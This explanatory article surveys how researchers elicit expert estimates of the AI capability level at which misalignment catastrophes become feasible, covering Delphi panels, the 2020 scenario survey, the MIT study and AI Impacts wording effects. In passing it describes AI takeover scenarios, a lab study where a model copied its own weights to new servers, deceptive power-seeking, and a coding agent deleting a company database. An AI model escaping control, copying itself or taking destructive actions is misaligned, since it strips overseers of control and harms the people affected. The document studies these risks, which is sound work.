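# Asking Experts How Capable AI Must Be for Misalignment Catastrophes to Become Feasible

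## What it means to ask experts for a capability threshold

In AI safety, a capability threshold is the level of ability at which a harmful scenario becomes feasible, or at which a policy requires somebody to act. People describe such levels in words ("can run a company unaided"), by comparison with humans ("better than the best hackers") or as a score on a test. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and the question there is how capable a system would have to be to escape control or disempower people. Governments and AI companies would like to know so that they can have strict safeguards in place before anyone builds such a system, without paying for them years before they are needed.

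The outcome most often discussed is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, though other definitions differ, even on how capable the system must be. The report says that experts disagree about what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have no consensus on which capabilities matter, which simpler skills make them up, or how much of each would be enough. Because of this, its advice to policymakers centers instead on where people deploy a system and what they let it do.

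### Why researchers fall back on judgment

Researchers can't learn the threshold from past events. Stix and colleagues reviewed 40 loss of control scenarios in the AI literature and found 12 concrete enough to plot by severity and persistence. All 12 were worse than anything AI had caused by late 2025. Researchers also can't test for the threshold directly, because that would mean giving a capable, misaligned system a real chance of taking over.

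Researchers can test pieces of the problem. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to new servers. But a real loss of control would need several capabilities working together, over a long time and outside the laboratory, and Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities may interact in ways nobody yet understands well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test score is an input to a risk estimate. The score doesn't measure harm or likelihood, so someone has to work out how it relates to harm.

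For now, estimates of a capability threshold usually rest on people's opinions. Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain such opinions, often as probabilities, from knowledgeable people where data are missing. In the talk *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan stresses that it should not serve as a cheap alternative to doing the science. The paper behind the talk, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, adds that on some topics there are no experts whose knowledge gives them a basis for prediction.

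Judging whether an AI takeover is feasible draws on knowledge of machine learning, computer security, and how states behave in a crisis. Few people know all three, and nobody has watched a takeover happen. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also quotes him saying that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling." That is a good reason to distrust a bare number, but a weaker reason to distrust an expert's account of what a system would have to do at each step, because other people can at least check that account for gaps.

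### Three judgments in one answer

When a specialist says that an AI takeover is "pretty unlikely", her answer concerns a capability threshold only if she thinks no system will ever have the skills for it. She might instead expect systems to have the skills but never use them for a takeover, or think that none of this will happen until next century.

Feasibility here means that a system could cause the outcome if it tried, whether or not any system would try. Propensity is how likely a system is to use a capability harmfully. Better training might lower propensity without changing feasibility. An expert who trusts alignment research can therefore estimate a very low risk and still believe that AI systems will soon have the necessary capabilities.

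People confuse dates with thresholds, even though the two are fairly easy to tell apart. A forecaster may move her date for human-level AI ten years earlier because chips got cheaper, without changing her mind about what a human-level system could do to us. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also note that framing effects from a question's wording or layout can move estimated dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

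The capability threshold also depends on where the AI is deployed. Bengio and colleagues treat the deployment environment as a condition separate from capability and propensity. A system with access to cloud computing has ways to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, and a system that already runs part of a power grid needs less skill to damage it than one that must first break in. There is therefore no single threshold, and an expert who names a level without saying what access the system has gives an incomplete answer.

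### A threshold is a cut through a curve

Experts' views are more naturally pictured as a curve than as a single cutoff, because experts rarely believe that catastrophe is impossible just below some capability level and certain just above it. The horizontal axis shows the capability level, and the vertical axis shows the conditional probability of catastrophe, meaning its probability if AI has that level of capability. To get a threshold from the curve, someone must choose a risk they refuse to accept and find the capability level at which the curve reaches it.

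The overall risk figures that fill the newspapers are averages over this curve, weighted by how likely AI is to reach each level:

P(catastrophe by 2050) = Σ P(L is the highest level AI reaches by 2050) × P(catastrophe by 2050 | L)

An example with invented experts, levels and percentages shows how much the average can hide. The experts, Ana and Ben, agree entirely about how fast AI will progress.

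| Highest level AI reaches by 2050 | Chance of this (Ana and Ben agree) | Ana's chance of catastrophe at this level | Ben's chance of catastrophe at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Runs a month-long office project unaided | 40% | 0% | 5% |
| 2. Matches leading professionals at all desk work | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 3. Far outstrips the best people in every field | 20% | 40% | 20% |

Ana's overall risk is 0.4 × 0% + 0.4 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%. Ben's is 0.4 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%. A survey that collected only the totals would show them in perfect agreement.

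If the line is drawn at a 5% chance of catastrophe, Ben's curve reaches it at level 1 and Ana's at level 2, so Ben looks more worried. If it is drawn at 25%, Ana's threshold is level 3 and Ben has no threshold on the scale, so Ana looks more worried. Where to draw the line depends on how much risk a society will bear, and Touzet and colleagues leave that choice to policymakers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting the line for deliberate misuse of AI by expected harm, which accounts for both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

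Experts can also agree about every threshold but disagree about the overall risk. A third expert might have the same curve as Ana but expect faster progress, with chances of 10%, 40% and 50% for the three levels. Her overall risk would be 22%, more than double Ana's.

Even the full curve does not isolate feasibility. Ana's 40% at level 3 might come from an 80% chance that takeover is feasible at that level and a 50% chance that, if so, some system tries and succeeds. It might also come from a 40% chance that takeover is feasible and a 100% chance that, if so, some system tries and succeeds. If "feasible" means "more likely than not to be possible", level 3 is past the threshold in the first case but not in the second. Splitting an estimate into conditional steps and multiplying their probabilities is called decomposition. Without it, nobody can tell from Ana's figure whether she is worried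 about AI's capabilities or its behavior.

### The instruments

The cheapest way to collect judgments is a one-off survey, in which each person answers once and alone. It can reach thousands of people, and researchers can measure framing effects directly by randomly assigning different wordings to different groups. But it is a poor way to find out what respondents had in mind. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The question, as quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), mentions no capability level, so each respondent had to imagine one.

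The Delphi method adds more rounds. Experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which studies language models as substitutes for the human panel, traces the method's core principles to 1963 work by Dalkey and Helmer. The later rounds let experts notice that they misread a question or missed an argument. They also make answers converge, and it is easy to mistake this agreement for knowledge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 experts, counted a rating as consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than half equaled the median. A panel can meet this standard even if each member has a different AI system in mind.

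A variant called the Policy Delphi may suit thresholds better, because its purpose is to map disagreements and the assumptions beneath them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used it with 29 European experts on AI governance. If Ana and Ben sat on such a panel, the crossing of their curves would be a result worth reporting, whereas a consensus-seeking panel would try to eliminate it.

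Forecasting panels survey the same people repeatedly, and they often include superforecasters, generalists with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Repeated surveys show how opinion shifts as AI improves, and questions that resolve soon give each member a track record. But those questions are far removed from the question of whether AI will take over. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the weaknesses of AI forecasting generally, and takeover forecasts will never resolve in a useful way. If a takeover happens, no one will be around to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, that won't show that a forecast of 10% was wrong.

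Structured interviews cover fewer experts in more depth. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) drew on 17 interviews, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked specialists which milestones they expected on the way to AI that does AI research. An interviewer can press an expert to specify what the AI must be capable of, and the expert can reject the interviewer's definition and propose a better one. But 17 interviews are too few to show how common a view is, and answers are hard to compare when interviewees each define their own terms.

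In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. They look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. If learning that AI systems can copy themselves across the internet would double a sceptic's estimate, then that capability is on the steep part of the sceptic's curve. The method is good at finding steep parts, but it doesn't give the height of the curve on either side of them. A crux for one pair of opponents also may not change other experts' estimates.

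### Safeguards from elicitation research

Researchers in other fields have asked experts for numbers for decades and have developed rules for doing it. ISPOR's *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, written for healthcare decisions, introduces five common protocols. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, compare three of them in detail and acknowledge that much of the advice comes from good practice and has never been properly tested.

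The first step is to write a question that every expert will understand in the same way and whose answer can be verified, at least in principle. "Could AI become dangerous?" meets neither requirement. A question that comes much closer is "Could a system that matches professional programmers, with internet access and no human approving its actions, keep itself running for a month against its developer's efforts to stop it?"

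Under the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a degree of confidence that the truth lies between the bounds. This is meant to curb overconfidence. For one-off events such as a takeover, the bounds have no strict meaning because there is no long-run frequency for them to bracket. Hanea and colleagues would still ask for them, because they think giving bounds makes experts consider how they might be wrong, but would use only the best guess in the calculation. They call this reasoning a sensible intuition that hasn't been tested enough.

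Experts should first answer privately and give written reasons, so that nobody simply defers to the most famous person. Fame is a poor guide because, as Hanea and colleagues report, credentials and peer recommendations do not correlate with how well someone judges uncertain facts. They prefer a varied group, in practice of four to ten people. Beyond about 12, each extra expert adds very little to an average. Surveying thousands of experts therefore teaches us a great deal about what a profession thinks, but perhaps not much more about AI than surveying a well-chosen dozen would.

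The most demanding safeguard is to test experts on questions whose answers are known or soon will be. The results show which experts judge uncertainty well, and the protocol known as Cooke's classical model gives those experts more weight. According to Hanea and colleagues, weighting by performance usually beats a simple average, but they insist that the test questions should resemble the real ones, since skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. This requirement is hard to meet for the threshold question, because an organiser can test experts on next year's benchmark scores or the outcomes of past cyberattacks, but has no completed takeover attempts, successful or failed, to test them on.

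The remaining choice is how to combine the experts' answers. An equal-weight average is simple and often does well. Some protocols instead have the group discuss their answers and agree on a joint estimate. When experts belong to different schools of thought, it may be better not to combine their answers at all. For example, Ana and Ben's answers average 2.5%, 7.5% and 30% at levels 1, 2 and 3, so with the line at 10% the threshold falls at level 3. Ben's answers alone would put it at level 2. Averaging hides his lower threshold and produces a curve that neither of them believes.

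All of this takes time, and asking for a curve takes far longer than asking for a single number. Hanea and colleagues relay the advice that 20 questions are a reasonable day's work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks had ten risk factors and five capability levels, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason.

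### The indirect routes

Perhaps for that reason, no published study appears to ask experts directly how capable a misaligned AI would have to be for a catastrophe to become feasible. Researchers have approached the question indirectly, and the formula above helps show what each approach yields.

Some surveys ask only for the total risk, as in the 2023 question about "future AI advances". Others ask for the weights, meaning the probability of each level of AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, forecasters judged how likely AI is to reach various levels by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards rank at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. The scale measures impact on society, so readers can infer little about what the AI can do from even a confident answer, and nothing about the risk at each level.

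Questions that fix a capability level first are more useful for finding thresholds. A researcher can define one level and ask experts for the probability of each later step towards disaster, which gives one point on the curve of risk against capability, broken down by step. Forecasters can also estimate risk under both slow and fast progress, as some did for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. This gives more than one point, though "fast progress" bundles many capabilities together. The most complete version comes from research on misuse. For *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts gave a separate estimate at every capability level, so their answers trace the curve, but the threat in that study is a human attacker with an AI tool.

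Other researchers ask specialists which capabilities an AI would need for a takeover, or which findings would change their minds. The answers can show which capabilities to measure without showing how advanced they must be before the danger begins.

A survey can also ask experts to assume the catastrophe instead of the capability. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked researchers to suppose that an AI catastrophe had already happened and judge which scenario had caused it. One scenario specified how capable the AI was, describing a single system "sufficiently capable for complete world domination". The answers give the probability of a scenario given catastrophe. To find a threshold, we have to convert this into the probability of catastrophe given a capability, which takes Bayes' rule and estimates of the overall chance of catastrophe and the chance that AI reaches that capability.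 Many studies ask experts to rate how likely or severe a scenario is but don't specify a capability level, so each expert has to assume one.

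## Panels that rated scenarios and left the capability level open

Two studies asked experts about AI catastrophes one scenario at a time and let them decide how capable the AI in each scenario was. In 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused a catastrophe and to judge what kind it was. In late 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked a much broader panel how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030.

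### The 2020 scenario survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent their survey to 135 prominent researchers in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and 75 replied. Most of the people invited worked at organisations that specialise in AI safety or governance. The best-known catastrophe scenario at the time came from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. It had attracted criticism, and other writers had proposed alternatives, often only in blog posts, but nobody knew which scenarios researchers in the field believed.

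Respondents assumed that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, meaning roughly that humanity had died out or permanently lost most of its potential. They then gave probabilities to five scenarios and to "other":

- A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. The survey called this "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book.
- Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence. Once these are capable enough, they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence over the future.
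- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
- Developments in AI worsen a war between humans, and the humans' own deliberate acts cause the catastrophe.
- Someone causes the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind.

The median probability for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the five scenarios and 25% for "other". These figures alone could give the impression that the researchers had no strong views and spread their probability evenly.

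Nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The average distance from the mean was 13 percentage points for that scenario and between 9 and 18 points for the others. If respondents had instead split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the mean for every option would have been about 17%. One sixth of respondents would have been 83 points from that mean and the rest 17 points, for an average distance of about 28 points. The real respondents were roughly halfway between agreement and that extreme.

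Most respondents also doubted their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 ("I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

The medians for the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves take or erode human control add up to at most 37.5%. But when the researchers added up each respondent's own probabilities for those three, the median total was 50%. Misaligned AI was therefore the leading worry, but many respondents evidently put a lot of weight on one or two of these scenarios and disagreed about which. That disagreement matters for the capability question because a single powerful system and a crowd of weaker ones may need quite different capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

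The survey also asked whether respondents had changed their minds since entering the field, and 69% had lowered their probability for the single hostile AI. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that this doesn't show respondents came to think such a system harder to build or less dangerous, because the answers are shares of a fixed total. When someone thinks of a new way for things to go wrong, the older scenarios must lose some of their share, even if they seem as plausible as before.

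### Overlaps and an elastic definition

The three researchers said that they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again, and that readers should treat the results as one piece of evidence among many. They also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped, although they had tried to prevent this with exclusions. For example, the scenario about easy-to-measure goals left out every case in which a single hostile AI or a group of influence-seeking AIs also took over. A respondent who expected such goals to weaken human control first and lead to a takeover later had to count the whole sequence as a takeover. The researchers had no rule for other overlaps. If a terrorist deliberately builds an AI that is hostile to humanity and it conquers the world, the result fits both the misuse scenario and the single hostile AI scenario.

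The definition of the catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this would include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without human-level AI, if a well-aligned AI would have prevented the war. The researchers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have made this clear, though they guessed that most respondents never thought of them. Such cases are awkward for anyone looking for a capability threshold, because they count as AI catastrophes even though no AI caused them.

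### Why the shares don't give a threshold

Both takeover scenarios describe the AI's capability only as "sufficiently capable", which defines the threshold by what happens once an AI crosses it. Respondents who accepted the scenario accepted that some level of capability would be enough, but had no chance to say whether they meant a system somewhat better than a good hacker or one that outthinks every government.

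Even the probability of disaster at that unspecified level can't be calculated from the survey answers alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two respondents give identical answers. Both put the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI at 20% and attribute 10% of that risk to the single hostile AI, so each gives this scenario a 2% chance. One of them thinks there is a 4% chance that anyone ever builds an AI capable of dominating the world. For her, the chance of disaster if someone does build one is 2% ÷ 4%, or 50%. The other thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds one, which makes the risk from such a system only 2.5%.

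The system in the scenario can dominate the world by definition, so the 50% and the 2.5% also aren't estimates of feasibility. These two people disagree about propensity, which is whether the system would have hostile goals and act on them.

### The MIT Delphi study

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a three-round Delphi study with the University of Queensland between September and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. The researchers invited some experts directly, others came by referral, and anyone could nominate themselves on a public form. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried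 than the average expert.

Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. For each one, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", in which nobody adds new safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

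Two of the 24 risks relate to misalignment. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" covers skills such as deception, weapons development, hacking and self-proliferation (spreading copies of itself). "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is misalignment itself. About 120 experts claimed expertise in each risk.

| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Same, with pragmatic mitigations |
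|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 21.5% runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. This range reflects how precisely the researchers measured the panel's average opinion. It doesn't show how much individual experts differed or that the true risk lies between those numbers.

The definitions of the top and bottom rows overlap, so the rows don't separate capability from motives. The harm from dangerous capabilities can come from malicious people, misaligned systems or malfunction, so the 21.5% includes terrorists who get help from a chatbot. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines misalignment to include systems that use deception to seek power. A misaligned AI that copies itself across the internet and attacks power stations belongs in both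 rows. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, accordingly warns against adding the probabilities together.

### What changed between rounds

Between rounds, experts saw feedback on misalignment that included histograms of the ratings, a summary written by a language model, and the experts' original comments.

The paper reports pooled severity ratings and does not compare the rounds, so changes in the experts' views are visible mainly in their written comments. One expert changed their scores for competition between AI developers after reading other people's comments and concluding that some quite severe scenarios start with companies cutting corners. Another, rating environmental harm, kept their second-round answer. A third disputed a claim in the summary that AI has no true goals, arguing that a coding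 agent that deletes a company's database while trying to finish a job is pursuing a goal in every sense that matters.

The survey form also filled in each person's earlier answers. This saved a lot of work on a very long questionnaire, but it made it easiest to leave answers unchanged. An expert who kept the same rating for three rounds may have read nothing that changed her mind, or she may have been too tired to reconsider it.

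The study applied its strict test for consensus only to the questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The researchers thought such a test unsuitable for severity, where each answer was a probability distribution. The experts' average severity ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, in the middle of the scale, but the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. Misalignment and dangerous capabilities were among the topics with more disagreement, which the researchers attributed to the lack of any historical record on which to base estimates. That lack surely contributed, but the experts may also have had in mind AI systems with different levels of capability.

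### How low the bar for catastrophe was

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, threatened humanity's existence, cost at least $100 billion, cut off power in several countries, or created a total surveillance state. Experts considered ten kinds of harm in all and had to go by whichever was worst. A misaligned trading system that wiped out $100 billion without hurting anybody would get the same rating as human extinction.

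The researchers knew the anchors were uneven. They first set the financial bar at $10 billion, then raised it when pilot testers said it was too low, since some AI risks may already do that much damage in a year. They also suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in badness to 100 million deaths than to one million. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave less detail. It put the chance of dangerous AI weapons capabilities or mass harm at one in five and described the harm as something that "could kill millions", although an expert could have contributed to that figure while expecting no deaths.

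The researchers cite forecasting tournaments in which participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, with a threshold of 800 million deaths, between 0.01% and 0.35%. The MIT figure for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times higher. The death threshold must explain some of that gap, but the tournaments also had different participants, and the researchers note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

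Every AI takeover would count as a catastrophe on this scale, so if the panel's answers are consistent, its average probability for a takeover by a misaligned AI before late 2030 can't be higher than the 17% for misalignment. It could be almost zero. Anyone who gave catastrophe more than zero points must have thought that some system that might exist by 2030 could do at least $100 billion of damage, or something comparably bad, by pursuing the wrong goals. That is a judgment about feasibility, but it concerns a much smaller disaster than takeover, and it describes the necessary capability only as whatever AI might have by 2030.

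### Same rating, different machines

A date is a poor substitute for a capability level because experts disagree about what AI will be able to do by then. The researchers chose a five-year horizon partly to leave room for sudden jumps in capability. Each expert had to guess how big those jumps would be, and readers can't separate that guess from the rating.

In their comments on misalignment, experts assumed very different levels of AI capability. One expected that by 2030 frontier models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and thought this would be enough for sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Another expected a growing number of narrow AIs rather than a single powerful system. Each would optimise something like profit or user engagement, and their many small failures would add up. A third doubted that AI tools were advanced enough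 to form their own goals, except perhaps in private testing. The comments on dangerous capabilities varied just as much. One person argued that AI-enhanced drones had already caused severe harm in Ukraine, while others were thinking of future models that could help novices make biological weapons.

Suppose two experts, Chloe and Dan, have views on misalignment like those of the first two, and each gives it a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. The percentages are invented.

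| | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| AI she or he has in mind | Many narrow agents, each about as capable as those of 2025 | One system that can do two weeks of engineering work unaided |
| Chance that it is in use by 2030 | 85% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is | 20% | 34% |
| Catastrophe she or he expects | Over $100 billion in losses | Over a million deaths from attacks on infrastructure |
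| Rating | 17% | 17% |

Dan and Chloe both answered 17% on the survey form. If a developer then releases a system that can do two weeks of engineering work, Dan should double his estimate to 34%, but Chloe has no reason to change hers. Their shared 17% therefore wouldn't help a government decide whether the release called for emergency measures. They would also give the government opposite advice about where to set a threshold. Dan would watch for systems that can work alone for weeks. Chloe would say that the necessary capability arrived years ago, and would watch how many agents companies connect to one another.

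The study's comparison of policies has the same problem. Dan might lower his rating from 17% to 9% because he expects mitigations to slow AI development, cutting the chance that his system exists by 2030 from 50% to about 26%. The system would be just as dangerous when it did arrive. Or he might expect the system on schedule but with better controls, which cut the chance that it causes a catastrophe from 34% to about 18%. At least one panelist attributed much of the reduction in risk to slower AI progress. The eight-point fall in the panel's average therefore combines the effects of later arrival and safer systems, in unknown proportions.

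The researchers recognised that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm and interpreted "pragmatic mitigations" as different policies. Differences in the experts' assumptions about capability are harder to dismiss as noise, because those assumptions determine what the experts would say about next year's AI.

### The question nobody asked

The form would have captured most of this with one more question, placed after an expert had given catastrophe some points: "What is the least capable AI that could cause the catastrophe you have in mind?" The options might have been an AI already in use in 2025, one that can do two weeks of skilled computer work unaided, one that matches leading professionals at all such work, and one that far surpasses them.

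Chloe and Dan would have ticked different boxes. The whole panel's answers would have shown how much of the 17% came from people who thought existing systems were already capable enough. They would also have helped explain why the experts disagreed about catastrophe. If experts who ticked the same box gave similar probabilities, the disagreement would be mostly about capability. Widely different probabilities within a box would have to come from something else, such as when the experts expected such a system or how well they expected its developers to control it.

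A question about capability level would have suited a Delphi study particularly well, because the panel could have debated the answers. The experts who read one another's comments could already see that some colleagues had a single powerful system in mind and others had many weak ones, but the form had no place to record which they meant.

A modified version of the question would also have worked in the 2020 survey. Respondents who gave some probability to a takeover could have said what "sufficiently capable" meant to them, and whether many influence-seeking AIs could each be less capable than a single hostile one would need to be.

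It is fair to object that the extra question would have given the experts more work. The MIT researchers had already declined to split their risks into finer categories because the experts had so much to rate. But only two of the 24 risks needed the extra question, and it takes one tick to answer. The answer would still not show how likely catastrophe becomes once an AI reaches the chosen level. To work that out, the researchers would also have had to ask how likely such an AI was to exist by 2030. Dividing Dan's 17% for catastrophe by his 50% for such an AI existing gives 34%, the figure a policymaker would want.

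## How question wording moves answers: the AI Impacts surveys

The MIT panel and the 2020 respondents each saw one version of their questions, so nobody knows how much another version would have changed the results. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been measuring the effect of wording since 2016 in its surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It gives randomly chosen groups different wordings of similar questions. Because the groups differ only by chance, a large difference in their answers has to come from the questions.

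The biggest round took place in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in 2025. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, so people worried about extinction had little special reason to take part. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey's methods, Grace adds that respondents who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%.

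AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The median forecast for advanced AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues. The dates from the 2023 round are therefore outdated. The gaps between answers to different wordings are still useful, because the groups answered in the same month and had seen the same AI systems.

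### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked one group when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defining it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

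The first group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047, and the second group's in 2116. This gap is odd because if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. In 2022 the two dates were 2060 and 2164. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 round, which had 352 respondents. In that round, the forecasts were 122 years for full automation and about 45 years for high-level machine intelligence.

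Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point out that the questions differed in more than whether they asked about tasks or occupations. Only the group forecasting tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before making its forecast, the other group had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or confused what machines could do with what employers would adopt.

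The warm-up questions are an example of unpacking, or splitting a category into parts so that people consider cases they would otherwise overlook. Respondents asked about "every task" may picture a very clever computer, but those who have just spent a minute thinking about surgeons have the hard cases in mind.

Questions that sound alike can also have different correct answers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed people about the effect of AI tools on their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but estimated that the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both answers could be right, since people may use AI to speed up low-value work. The AI Impacts dates of 2047 and 2116 are harder to reconcile.

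It is unclear which date deserves more trust. Thinking about hard cases is good forecasting practice, which favours the later date. But Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they entered it. Projecting that pace forward gives a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. However, the projection covers only the respondents' own areas, so it is of little use for predicting when a robot will be able to rewire a house.

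Articles that report the forecasts usually give only the earlier date. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two forecasts, and six of those gave only the one for tasks. He proposes pooling the two sets of answers with equal weight and taking the median, which gives a 50% date of 2073. This would stop writers from choosing the date they prefer. But neither group forecast 2073, and Adamczewski finds that opinions on full automation by 2100 cluster around nearly impossible and nearly certain.

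### Asking for a year or for a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied how respondents gave their forecasts. Half received fixed probabilities and filled in the number of years until AI would reach the milestone with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The other half received fixed years and filled in the probabilities. Adamczewski gives the median raw answers:

| What respondents filled in | Every task | Every occupation |
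|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

In the column for tasks, people who filled in years put a 50% chance at 20 years, while people who filled in probabilities gave only 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. When Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, the gap was similar, with 50% at 17 years against 34. They found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

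Anchoring is a likely cause. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, so a form that mentions 40 years makes 40 years look like a normal wait. A form that asks when the chance will reach 90% implies that it eventually will, and someone who doubts that AI will ever do every job can object only by writing an enormous number. A few people evidently did, because the mean answer for a 90% chance of full automation was about a million years. AI Impacts measured the size of the effect but not its cause, so anchoring remains a guess.

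Almost all the medians in the table are round numbers. Someone who expects 23 years will write 20 or 25, which hardly matters for a forecast of that length. Rounding matters more for small probabilities, where the difference between 1% and 5% is a factor of five.

### Four questions about extinction

To measure the risk of extinction, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions. All of them asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", but they differed in the cause or the time limit:

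| Cause and time limit in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end in catastrophe, so the second row can't coherently be higher than the first, yet it was. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so luck is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round had a gap in the same direction, with means of 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances in general.

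Unpacking would explain this. "Future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of their own route to disaster, and some will think of none, whereas "inability to control" supplies one. This is a problem for anyone interested in misalignment, because the question closest to the subject is also the one whose wording seems to have raised the answers. Rounding exaggerates the increase in the median. Few people answer 7%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about a fifth.

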